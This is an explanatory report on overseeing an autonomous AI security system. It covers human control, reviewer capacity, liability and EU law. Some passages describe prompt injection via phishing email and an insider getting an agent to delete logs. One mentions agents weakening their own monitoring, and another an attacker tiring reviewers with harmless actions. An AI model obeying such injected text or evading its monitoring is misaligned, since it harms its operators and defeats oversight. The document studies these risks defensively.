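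CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file had reached 8.5 million devices by then. These were less than one per cent of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. Those had to stay online long enough to download the corrected file, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart on a wired network, which connects faster than wi-fi, so the download might finish before the next crash. If that failed, somebody had to start the computer in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows, and delete the file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*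 notes that staff had to do this on each computer unless their administrators could automate it. Computers with encrypted disks could also need a recovery key.

Repairing 5,000 laptops by hand at 15 minutes each would take the energy company 1,250 hours of work, or more than three weeks for a team of ten. It would also need the recovery keys, so it should not keep the only copy on a server that might crash with the laptops.

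CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. By 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99 per cent of what it had been before the update. That figure includes sensors on computers that never crashed, so it does not measure how many of the computers that did crash had recovered.

### What staged release can catch

CrowdStrike now releases each new content file to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, called rings. Between stages, the company watches for crashes, sudden increases in false positives and slow performance, and it can withdraw the file before the next ring receives it. If a first ring had contained 1 per cent of the 8.5 million computers that crashed in July 2024, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, the update would have crashed 85,000 computers.

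Customers also gained controls. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes separate update schedules for test systems, ordinary workstations and critical infrastructure, and an option to stay on a particular content version. The sensor can also detect that a computer keeps crashing and automatically put it into safe mode. This addresses the cause of the slow recovery, because the computer no longer depends on a download or a technician's visit. These descriptions are the company's own, and it would take another faulty update to really test the changes.

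Staged release works well against crashes, which appear within minutes. It is less effective against a rule that misses attacks, because a ring in which nothing happens looks healthy. It also delays protection. If each of three rings waits an hour, computers outside them go without the new rule for three hours, while criminals take an average of 29 minutes to move on from the first machine.

The energy company would probably put its control room computers in the last group, since a crash there would do the most harm, but so would a missed attack. A delay of a few hours is a reasonable compromise if a named person can shorten it when attackers are already using the technique the new rule detects.

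### Urgent patches in November 2026

Software patches involve the same choice between speed and caution. Within a week in November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. US officials found no sign of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio called "completely unrelated" (ABC News, *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*, 2026).

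Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to urgent patching, after which he said some systems did "not come back up" as expected. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that an alert in October had warned of flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The NSA said only that the outage occurred during "scheduled routine maintenance". Neither Clayton's account nor the NSA's mentions an autonomous security system.

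The outage is still relevant to an autonomous system, because TNO wants Athena to find and patch weaknesses continuously across the whole network. Senator Mark Warner told ABC News that AI now finds flaws so quickly that organisations feel pressure to patch them immediately, often all at once. An autonomous system could patch faster than any human team, but it could also take down more machines at once. The energy company could cap the number of machines that restart at the same time. If two servers do the same job, the system should patch one and wait until that server is working again before restarting the other.

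But waiting leaves machines easier to attack once a patch is public. According to a Google report cited by Grantham-Philips and colleagues, attackers use AI to study security patches and work out which flaws they fix. So the company should keep the wait short for machines that can be reached from the internet.

Some faults take longer to appear than anyone could practically wait. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer. The failure came months later, on 11 November, so trying the fix on a test group for a few days would probably have revealed nothing wrong. For faults like this, the company needs a way to remove a fix long after releasing it.

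### Who guards the guardian?

Anyone who controls the stop command can turn off the company's defences, so intruders have good reason to try to take control of that command. Bosch and colleagues call a system like Athena "the ultimate target for advanced attackers" and ask, "Who guards the guardian?" They list several things that need protection, including the system's training data, software and communications, but they leave the question open. If an outside firm runs the system, the company also has to trust that firm with deep access to its network.

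An intruder who takes over the system can shut the company down without ransomware, by having it isolate the company's servers. An attacker may also be able to misuse the system without breaking in. The Australian guidance describes how a phishing email can contain hidden instructions that lead an agent monitoring the mailbox to download malicious software. In another example, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, using authority that the insider does not have.

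Records of such an attack can look normal because a trusted agent carried it out. The guidance therefore recommends preventing agents from writing to the logs, requiring a person to approve any log deletion, and comparing agents' reports with independent records. These precautions are useful even without an intruder, since OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

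Attackers can use a company's own AI against it, as they did in the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers staged a sham job interview, tampered with software that developers use and exploited one of the company's AI tools. The AI helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets, according to *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026).

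These reports describe an internal AI tool, not a security system, so they are only indirect evidence about autonomous defence. But an autonomous security system would usually have broader access than an office tool, which would make it more useful to a thief.

Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours. The average loss was about $1.6 billion an hour. A cap on hourly withdrawals could have reduced the loss if the attackers could not change it from the engineers' computers. The same condition applies to the energy company's cap on isolations.

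Binance afterwards rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials connected with the affected engineers, according to Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*. Withdrawing credentials is also the most reliable way to stop a hijacked security system, because it works even if the system does not follow commands. The Australian guidance recommends keeping a register of approved agents and having every service refuse any agent not on it. If the operator removes the security system from the register, firewalls and laptops will reject its commands. This fails if a device relies on a stored approval, so devices have to check the register before each action.

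The company also has to prevent an intruder from using these controls against it. One operator should be able to halt isolations immediately, because the halt expires automatically and leaves the sensors running. Switching off the whole defence should require two people with separate accounts. At night, the second person could be someone in the plant's control room.

Bosch and colleagues also ask what should happen when communication drops. Under the Australian guidance, agents should by default stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This default suits an agent that approves invoices better than one that defends a network, because an attacker may have cut the connection to make the agent stop. But if the agent continues with full authority, the operator cannot correct it.

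Elsewhere, the guidance recommends that agents keep some functions when others fail, which suggests a compromise. A laptop that loses contact with the central system could keep the power to isolate itself for an hour, but not the power to affect other machines. The firewall could keep its existing rules. The plant link could stay as the control room set it at the start of the shift, and the staff there could have a physical switch beside them to cut it. The switch works without the network, and the staff can check whether an engineer is halfway through a repair before using it.

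## Meaningful human control and where it runs out

The switch in the control room is useful because the people beside it can find out whether a repair is under way. An operator at home with the same switch, and no way to learn about the repair, could disconnect the plant but could not judge whether to do so. This operator lacks what is usually called meaningful human control, which TNO made a key requirement for Athena. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments agreed that people must keep such control, although nobody had yet worked out what it required.

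### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the standard definition of meaningful human control. It adapts a philosophical theory in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia may fail the first condition, because they see good reason to run outside and help a neighbour but can't. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons but fail the second, because the reasons are somebody else's. The definition sets two matching conditions for machines.

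*Tracking* means that the system's behaviour changes when the relevant human reasons, or the facts behind them, change. The energy company has good reasons both to keep attackers away from its machinery and to let engineers finish repairs. If its security system would cut the plant link whether or not an engineer was halfway through a repair, it does not track the second reason.

A good record does not prove that a system is tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that accurately distinguished wolves from huskies, but did so by detecting snow in the background. A security system that has seen attacks only at night may be reacting to the time of day, and nobody will notice until it mistakes a night-time repair for an attack.

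*Tracing* means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the supplier's programmers know that their detector confuses repairs with intrusions, but assume that the customer will allow for this. The customer's head of security accepts responsibility but believes the detector is nearly perfect. No one understands both things, so the condition fails. Tracing is meant to prevent harm as well as to find someone who must answer for it afterwards, because a person who understands both things has the knowledge and the motive to fix the detector.

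The definition does not require good aims, so a criminal could have meaningful control over malicious software. It also does not settle whose reasons count. The SOC wants to shut an attacker out, while the control room wants the pump to keep running. The company has to decide between them before an engineer can build a system that tracks the decision.

Approval, monitoring and an off switch can all contribute to meaningful control, but a company can have all three without it. A person who presses "approve" whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls nothing. Someone who monitors containments may understand them fully but have no way to change them. An off switch stops correct actions as well as wrong ones, and someone has to know when to use it. ISACA's *RSA 2026 the agent revolution is already here* reports that 56 per cent of respondents to a 2026 poll did not know how quickly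 they could halt an AI system after a security incident.

### Four properties to design for

Engineers cannot build "responsiveness to human reasons" directly, so *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that designers can work on. The right-hand column applies them to the plant link.

| Property | What it requires | At the energy company |
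|---|---|---|
| A moral operational design domain | Explicit limits on where the system can work and where it ought to | The system may not cut the link during a registered repair |
| Compatible representations | People and machines have matching pictures of the task and of each other's limits | Operator and system both know who is using the link, and which of them is in charge |
| Ability and authority | Whoever is responsible has the right to intervene, and the skill, information and time to do it | The operator may refuse a request and has time to phone the plant first |
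| Links between actions and people | People know they are responsible when they decide, and others can later find the decisions behind an action | Each rule has a named owner, and the log connects every action to a rule |

The first property is based on the car industry's operational design domain, which is the set of roads and conditions a self-driving system is built for. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a moral boundary to this technical one. For example, a hammer can injure a person as easily as it can drive a nail, but only driving the nail is an acceptable use.

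The third property, which is the one companies most often get only half right, is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A driver may have authority over a self-driving car but be unable to exercise it after losing track of the road. Similarly, a job description that puts an operator in charge of the plant link gives that operator authority, but not the ability to judge a request in two minutes.

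These properties came out of discussions among researchers from several disciplines, who illustrated them with automated cars and AI-based hiring. This falls short of showing that systems with all four properties cause less harm. The properties are more useful for finding gaps in a design than for certifying it as complete.

### Three versions of the energy company

*An analyst approves everything.* The company requires a person's approval for every action, and the analyst on duty gives it each time within a few seconds. The analyst adds nothing to tracking, because they would approve an action even if a repair were under way. Removing them would therefore not change any of the system's actions. The company may also have written looser rules than it would for a fully automatic system, trusting the analyst to catch mistakes. Tracing fails too if the head of security believes that the analyst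 checks each action, while the analyst believes that the machine is accurate.

*The system acts alone within carefully chosen limits.* It may isolate ordinary laptops, at most 20 an hour, but never one in the control room. The head of security has tested it, knows roughly how often it is wrong, has decided that losing a few hours of work is acceptable, and has signed the rule. This version can meet both conditions, because the system responds to the reasons behind the limits and its actions can be traced to someone who understood them. It has more meaningful control than the version with a person in the loop, even though no one is present to approve each action.

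*Another organisation's agent sets off the response.* A hospital's false warning leads the energy company's system to block a cloud provider, which cuts off the firm that services the turbines. The hospital's agent tracks the hospital's reasons, but nobody at the hospital knows about the turbines. The energy company's staff do know about them but never see the evidence for the warning. As it stands, this version meets neither condition.

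A failure of this kind occurred in financial markets in May 2010, when automated trading programs contributed to a "flash crash" in share prices (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, 2024). The programs acted faster and in greater numbers than people could manage, and new market rules followed.

In most large operations, no single person has the whole picture. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) cites work by the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof showing that militaries spread control over a cycle of planning and targeting instead of placing it at the moment of firing. Most organisations work similarly, but spreading control too thinly creates a responsibility gap. The energy company needs an employee who understands what an outside warning can do to its own network and owns the rule for handling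 it, even if that employee doesn't understand the hospital's detector. If that rule lets outside warnings raise an alert but not block a supplier, the company has regained control over its own part of the chain.

### Whether control before the loop is enough

The version with careful limits depends on decisions people made in advance, and weapons experts disagree about whether such decisions are enough. Roorda, whose argument Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, holds that an autonomous weapon can be under sufficient control even if no operator is involved in the attack itself, provided that commanders followed NATO's targeting procedures when they chose to deploy it. The robotics scholar Peter Asaro and others insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

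Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept Roorda's principle. They hold that control does not require a person to be close to the action in time or space, and that the reasons a system tracks may be those of its designers or of legislators. But they doubt that following today's procedures is enough, because a commander can follow them all and still misjudge the machine. They cite a list of questions a general would have to weigh beforehand, including whether the enemy could tamper with the software and whether staff could deactivate the weapon at once. A head of security has to weigh much the same questions before signing a containment rule.

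Control before the loop is probably enough for laptops, because the reasons for and against isolating one hardly vary from night to night and a mistake does little harm. For the plant link, however, the right decision depends on the load, the weather and any repair in progress. A rule written in March cannot account for those facts unless the system can detect them.

The company can make some of them detectable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that designers can change a machine's surroundings as well as the machine, for instance by giving self-driving cars their own lanes so that they never meet a cyclist. The energy company could require engineers to book every repair in a calendar that the security system reads. A rule written in advance could then respond to repairs, except those that somebody forgot to book. The company could also give the system data on the grid's load. Each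 addition makes the plant link a little more like the laptops, although the person who signed the rule also has to keep up with a system that learns and a network that changes. TNO's market director was therefore right that people can move "before the loop" for some actions, but wrong if he meant all of them.

### What the person in charge needs

Where the company keeps a person in or on the loop, that person must be able to affect the outcome. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four requirements for this. The operator who receives a request at 04:08 to cut the plant link could fail to meet any of them.

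*Causal power* is the ability to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues warn against pseudo-options, which only seem to offer this power. For example, refusing to cut the link is a pseudo-option if an automatic firewall disconnects the engineer anyway. A veto that lasts only a moment gives little more causal power.

*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to act well, including what each possible intervention would do. This knowledge need not be complete. An operator who knows that an engineer is repairing the pump can make a sound decision without understanding how the detector works.

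*Self-control* means being able to choose a course of action and carry it out. People may lack it when they are severely sleep-deprived or when their work is so dull that anyone's attention would wander. On-call security work can create both conditions.

*Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk. An operator can lack them without being malicious. A company gives analysts a reason to approve requests if it measures them by how fast they close requests, or if it demands a written report for every refusal but not for approvals. Sterz and colleagues note that accountability can have this effect, because people who expect to have to justify an override may not make one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, suggests that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely but cannot guarantee them.

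According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three requirements together make a person morally responsible. An operator with no real options is therefore a poor candidate for responsibility, regardless of the contract. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that, in an experiment that ended in a drone crash, overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

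*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes measuring oversight as the probability that a qualified person can override the system within a set time. A company could estimate this from records of how quickly people acknowledge requests, whether the override channels work, and whether someone qualified is on call. If the operator answered in time during 40 of 50 drills, the estimate would be 80 per cent.

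Reporting acknowledgement times is better than asserting that a human is in the loop, and it would expose a company whose night operator never picks up the phone. But an analyst who approves everything in three seconds would get an excellent score. Kang and colleagues say that the person must understand the action as well as be able to override it, and acknowledgement times don't measure understanding. The company would also need to report the share of planted mistakes that its operators stop.

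### Green's objection

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Many other rules have similar requirements. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, others required that a person have discretion to overrule the machine, and the most demanding called for "meaningful" human involvement.

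Green's first criticism is that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. An organisation can easily satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Giving people discretion to overrule the system does not help much either, because they are bad at telling which recommendations to reject. When London police used live facial recognition, officers judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from the advice of risk-scoring software, but typically in ways that make outcomes worse, so automation bias is only part of the problem. Even measures meant to make oversight "meaningful", such as explanations and instructions not to rely on the machine, have worked poorly in experiments.

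His second, more damaging criticism follows from the first. If the human check does not work, requiring one makes a flawed system look safe. Officials who would never have let the software decide alone allow it when a person oversees it, and that person gets the blame when it fails. Green argues that an organisation unwilling to use an algorithm without oversight has little evidence for using it with oversight. The energy company's board might reject a system that cuts off the plant by itself, then accept the same system once it has an "approve" button.

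Green's evidence comes largely from courts, police and welfare offices, where it may take years to learn whether a decision about a person was right, if anyone ever does. An operator deciding about the plant link can sometimes settle the main question with one telephone call. Sterz and colleagues also cite cases in which people caught machines' errors. The evidence therefore does not show that nobody can oversee a security system. But Green rightly puts the burden of proof on the organisation that relies on the human check, and security companies have published very little that would meet it.

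He would keep people involved but start oversight earlier, with institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why it suits the decision at all, show evidence that the planned human check works, and obtain public approval. The more discretion a decision calls for, and the less trustworthy the algorithm, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. By that test, software can handle account resets, but people should mainly control the plant link.

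Public approval is poorly suited to cyber security, because attackers could learn from a published list of thresholds how far they could go. The energy company could instead show its evidence in confidence to its regulator, its board and the plant's staff. The staff have the most to lose from a bad decision and would otherwise have no say in it.

### Forty-three seconds per action

Even an operator who meets all of Sterz's conditions can review only a limited number of actions. Suppose the company's system proposes 2,000 actions a day and a proper review takes three minutes. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours. The company has four analysts who can each spend six hours a day on reviews, which gives them 24 hours in total, or 43 seconds per action. In that time an analyst could read a short summary but couldn't ring the plant and wait for an answer.

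The company would need 17 analysts to review every action properly. Its four analysts can review 480 actions a day, or 24 per cent. The shortfall could be larger during a serious attack, which may produce 500 actions an hour. If the analysts take turns so that one is always reviewing, they can handle 20 an hour.

Spreading reviewers' time thinly over everything is probably the worst choice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how users who approve repeated prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the wider condition oversight saturation and warns that it can go unnoticed long before a failure gets through.

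*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models the effect using 125 actions by an AI coding agent, most of them hard to judge. A machine guard decided which actions to send to a simulated reviewer. In one setting, the reviewer was perfect for the first 50 reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further one. When the guard sent every action for review, 39 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22 per cent when it sent 72 per cent of the actions.

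The study had no human participants, and its result follows more or less directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. The best number of reviews can be lower than the maximum, and a company would have to test its own analysts to find that number.

The company therefore has to choose what its analysts will look at. Suppose ten of the 2,000 daily actions are wrong.

| Method | What people review | What stays unchecked |
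|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 480 actions, usually after they have taken effect | 1,520 actions, including seven or eight of the ten mistakes on an average day |
| Review by exception | The 480 actions that the system rates as riskiest or least certain | Mistakes that the system makes with confidence, or in actions it rates as harmless |
| A second machine | The actions to which the second machine objects | Mistakes that both machines make |

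**Sampling** is poor at stopping a single mistake, which has only a 24 per cent chance of being in the sample. It is much better at finding a repeated fault. If all ten mistakes come from one bad rule, the day's sample has about a 94 per cent chance of including at least one of them, though an analyst still has to recognise it. Sampling also gives the company an unbiased estimate of how often the system is wrong, because the system does not influence which actions people see.

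**Review by exception** has the most support in industry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft wants agents to escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions, and that Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core weakness. Security leaders at an August conference similarly advised automating reversible, high-volume tasks and keeping human approval for risky ones, according to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026). This is clearly right for the plant link, because the company can route every request involving the link to a person, regardless of the system's own assessment.

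Relying on the system to escalate exceptions to a person works less well when it has to estimate its own uncertainty. The system may classify a sign-in from a hotel at four in the morning as an attack with high confidence, and so never escalate it. Turan's guard could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly all the safe ones too, and a stronger AI model helped only a little. His test set was deliberately difficult, but attackers also try to make their actions hard to judge.

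Attackers can also target the reviewer. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hid one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the guard escalated 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer, the malicious action was approved 40 per cent of the time after 50 harmless ones. When the guard escalated 26 per cent, the attack never succeeded with streams shorter than about 100 actions. The lower escalation rate delays the attack but does not prevent it, because a patient attacker can send 250 harmless actions.

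A second machine can check all 2,000 actions. If it catches nine of the ten mistakes and wrongly objects to 5 per cent of the correct actions, analysts would have about 109 objections to resolve, which would take five and a half hours. As with paired detectors, catching nine in ten mistakes is realistic only if the two machines fail for different reasons. Machines from different suppliers can still make the same mistakes if both read the same incomplete inventory.

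The three methods leave different things unchecked, so the company should combine them. After resolving the second machine's objections, the analysts would have more than 18 hours left. They could review every request that concerns the plant, then use the remaining time to check a random sample of about 350 actions. The sample matters most for actions on which both machines agreed, because nobody would otherwise look at those again.

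### Overseeing policies instead of actions

Supporters of autonomy have a good reply to the arithmetic, which is that people do not have to review actions if they review what produces them. Suppose the 2,000 daily actions follow from 40 rules. Examining each rule for three hours every month would take 120 hours, compared with 3,000 for examining every action. The analysts could review the rules in a sixth of their time, during the day and with plant staff present.

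*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), which deals with AI in critical infrastructure, allows for systems that run without routine human intervention inside preset safety constraints, with a fallback if something fails. Kang and colleagues describe what such constraints could look like in a SOC. Their version of the operational design domain specifies which machines and accounts the system may act on, when it may act, how sensitive the data involved may be, and which responses it may use. A company might let the system isolate test machines at any time but require two people to approve anything that affects customers. If a rollback rehearsal fails, the system loses its authority to act until a rehearsal succeeds.

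This is a stronger form of control than 2,000 hurried approvals. It gives tracing a firm basis, because each rule has an owner who had time to understand it. It also lets people use abilities that reviewers rarely get to use at 43 seconds an action, such as asking whether a rule makes sense.

Policies fail when they leave out something the system encounters. Kang and colleagues work through a hypothetical case in which a system detects software renaming large numbers of files on an important server, classifies it as ransomware and isolates the server. The activity is an approved file migration, and the isolation interrupts a service that customers use. In their illustrative audit, the company passes three of the four checks, which cover record-keeping, human override and recovery. It fails the fourth only because nobody had entered the migration in the system's limits.

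A more careful author could have anticipated a migration, but not a new kind of attack. Suppose the company has a well-tested rule that isolates any laptop that contacts a known malicious address, with a cap of 20 an hour and an exemption for the control room. An intruder makes the SOC analysts' laptops contact such an address one after another, and the system isolates them all. Each isolation follows the rule and the total stays well below the cap, but within ten minutes nobody in the SOC can work. The rule's owner exempted the control room but didn't think to protect the people who watch the system.

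An analyst reviewing those actions one by one might have understood what was happening at the second laptop. When the company stops reviewing single actions, it gives up the chance that somebody will notice a pattern nobody had thought to look for. The experiments on tired and trusting reviewers suggest that an analyst could still miss such a pattern, but monthly policy reviews come too late to stop an attack that lasts an hour.

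Tests do not fill the gap, because they contain only attacks that someone has already imagined. The company also cannot count on the system to improvise. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) report in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that defence agents trained by trial and error in simulated networks choose containment actions quickly but struggle with context and with unfamiliar networks. Limits are more reliable, because a cap of 20 isolations works whether or not anyone understands the attack. But a cap restrains only the company's own system, not the intruder. If the system fails to recognise an attack, it can stay within every limit while the attacker reaches the turbines.

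The company can recover part of what it loses. It can let the operator on duty suspend a rule immediately instead of waiting for the monthly review. It can have the system send a request for help when conditions fall outside those it was tested in, although an attack that imitates ordinary activity will not trigger the request. It can also have one analyst read through the night's actions in order every morning. An analyst who saw four SOC laptops go offline in a row would recognize the problem at once, but this would be several hours after it happened.

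## Who answers for an autonomous action

If an analyst reviewing the night's actions finds one that did serious harm, the company has to work out who answers for it. Suppose a hospital's agent wrongly warns the energy company at 04:05 that attackers are using an internet address that belongs to the firm that services the plant. At 04:08 the company's security system connects the warning with an engineer's sign-in from a hotel and prompts the on-duty operator to approve cutting the plant link. The operator approves at 04:15. The engineer loses the connection halfway through repairing a pump, the plant shuts down, and customers lose power for three hours. The company puts the loss at €5 million.

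### Four kinds of responsibility

People who ask who was responsible for the blackout may mean who caused it, who had the authority to prevent it, who has to explain it, or who has to pay.

| Candidate | Part in causing it | Authority to prevent it | Duty to explain it | Likely to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Approved the cut | Could refuse this one request | Tells the company what they saw and did | Hardly ever, but may lose the job |
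| Energy company | Allowed the cut on this evidence, and kept no repair calendar that the system could read | Could change the rule, the system or the supplier | Answers to its regulator and customers | First in line |
| Vendor | Built a detector that confuses repairs with intrusions | Could improve the detector or warn customers | As far as the contract or the law requires | Often only up to a limit in the contract |
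| The hospital's agent | Sent the false warning | None over the plant | None, so the hospital has to answer for it | Owns nothing, so any claim is against the hospital |

The blackout in this example would not have happened without the approval, the rule, the detector's mistake and the false warning, so causation alone does not identify one responsible party. The authority each party had is a better guide. The operator could have refused one request, but only the company could have rewritten the rule, introduced a repair calendar or bought a different product.

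A full explanation has to come from several parties, because the vendor understands the detector and the hospital knows why its agent sent the warning. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that when several agents each make part of a decision, scattered logs can make it hard to tell which part went wrong. They recommend investigating incidents using CAST, a companion to Leveson's STPA method, to find out why each action made sense at the time. Aviation investigators keep explanation separate from blame, since a pilot who fears punishment has good reason to say little. An operator whose own manager runs the inquiry has the same reason to say little.

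The party that causes a loss may not pay for most of it. Nobody disputes that CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed Delta Air Lines' computers in July 2024. Delta put its losses at about $500 million, but CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited its liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of Delta's lawsuit go ahead, including a claim of gross negligence, which liability caps often don't cover. If the energy company's contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees of €200,000, the company bears at least €4.8 million of the loss, unless it can prove something like gross negligence or recover money elsewhere.

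Households may sometimes have a better claim than the company. The new EU product liability directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The directive also covers damage to private property, but not a company's lost income.

### The moral crumple zone

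In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the person nearest to a complex system, often its operator, takes the blame for a failure they could hardly control. This protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed. The light showed only that the system had ordered the valve to close. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

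A case from Arizona is less clear-cut. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and US accident investigators criticised the company's weak supervision of drivers. They also found that the driver was looking at her phone and would probably have had time to react if she had watched the road. She had more control than Elish's idea assumes, though she was doing a job that people are known to do badly.

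In cyber security, the 2017 theft of some 147 million people's data from Equifax, a US credit agency, is mixed evidence that blame falls on the person closest to a failure. The former chief executive told Congress that one employee had failed to pass on an order to install a patch, but by then the chief executive and the heads of IT and security had all left their jobs. Case studies such as these show that blame can shift down to the person closest to the failure, but not how often it does.

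The energy company's log shows the operator's name beside the words "approved, 04:15". The head of security signed the rule eight months earlier, the detector's weakness is described in a vendor's test report, and nothing records that the repair calendar was missing. An investigator who starts from the log will reach the operator first and may stop there. The company should therefore record exactly what the operator's screen showed and what it left out, along with the detector's version and the name of the rule's owner.

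### A named person who can refuse

Britain's NCSC appears to take the opposite position. In a May 2026 post on AI agents, which New Business republished, it insists that people remain accountable for the decision to deploy an agent, the access they give it, the safeguards around it and the consequences. Before connecting an agent to real systems, an organisation should know who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.

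There are good reasons to name the people responsible for an autonomous system's actions. Software has nothing to lose, and departments in a large company can pass a question among themselves until it is forgotten. A head of security who knows she will have to explain a blackout is more likely to ask, before approving the system, what its detector does during a pump repair.

Naming someone as responsible doesn't give them control. The NCSC asks for the people it has in mind to be "empowered and incentivised to intervene", so its position is much closer to Elish's than it first appears. The head of security could also become a crumple zone if the board refused to fund the repair calendar and then dismissed her over the blackout.

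| What the person needs | Head of security, before signing the rule | Operator, during an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can reject the product, narrow the rule or keep the system away from the plant | Can refuse or halt an action, with no more paperwork for refusing than for approving |
| Time | Weeks, including tests with plant staff | Enough to phone the control room and hear the answer |
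| Information | Error rates, the vendor's list of known weaknesses, and what a cut would do to the supply | The evidence, the gaps in it, and what happens if nobody acts |

The company's system requested approval, and the request expired 12 minutes later, at 04:20. In the earlier handover, an operator working quickly needed 20 minutes to decide. If the company set the 12-minute deadline without testing it, the mistake is the company's. The operator would bear more responsibility if the screen had displayed "Nobody has asked the control room" and they had approved the request without calling the control room.

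In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will govern a similar handover in self-driving cars. The person in the driver's seat will not be criminally liable for how an approved car drives itself. If the car signals that person to take over, they will become liable for the driving only after a transition period. The firm behind the technology will answer to a regulator. A company could write the same principle into its operators' contracts.

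### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. The provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that, as far as is appropriate, the people overseeing it can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
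- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act* points out that an energy company can be both provider and user, for instance if it builds its own system, and then has both sets of duties.

None of this applies yet to high-risk systems in energy supply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the date for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards were not ready. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

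According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the Act does not apply to a high-risk system already in use before December 2027 unless its design changes significantly or a public authority uses it. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private energy company that installs its system in November 2027 may therefore not have to comply with Article 14 for years. Because the system keeps learning, lawyers could dispute when that learning amounts to a significant change of design.

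### Does the Act cover cyber security?

The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is meant to be a "safety component" in running the electricity supply. Under Recital 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, components for use "solely for cybersecurity purposes should not qualify as safety components". On its face, that exempts the energy company's whole security system.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of worked examples, partly supports the exemption. It classifies AI that monitors an energy grid's networks for intruders as not high-risk. But that system only alerts security staff and operates separately from the technology that controls the grid, so the example doesn't cover a system that can disconnect a power plant.

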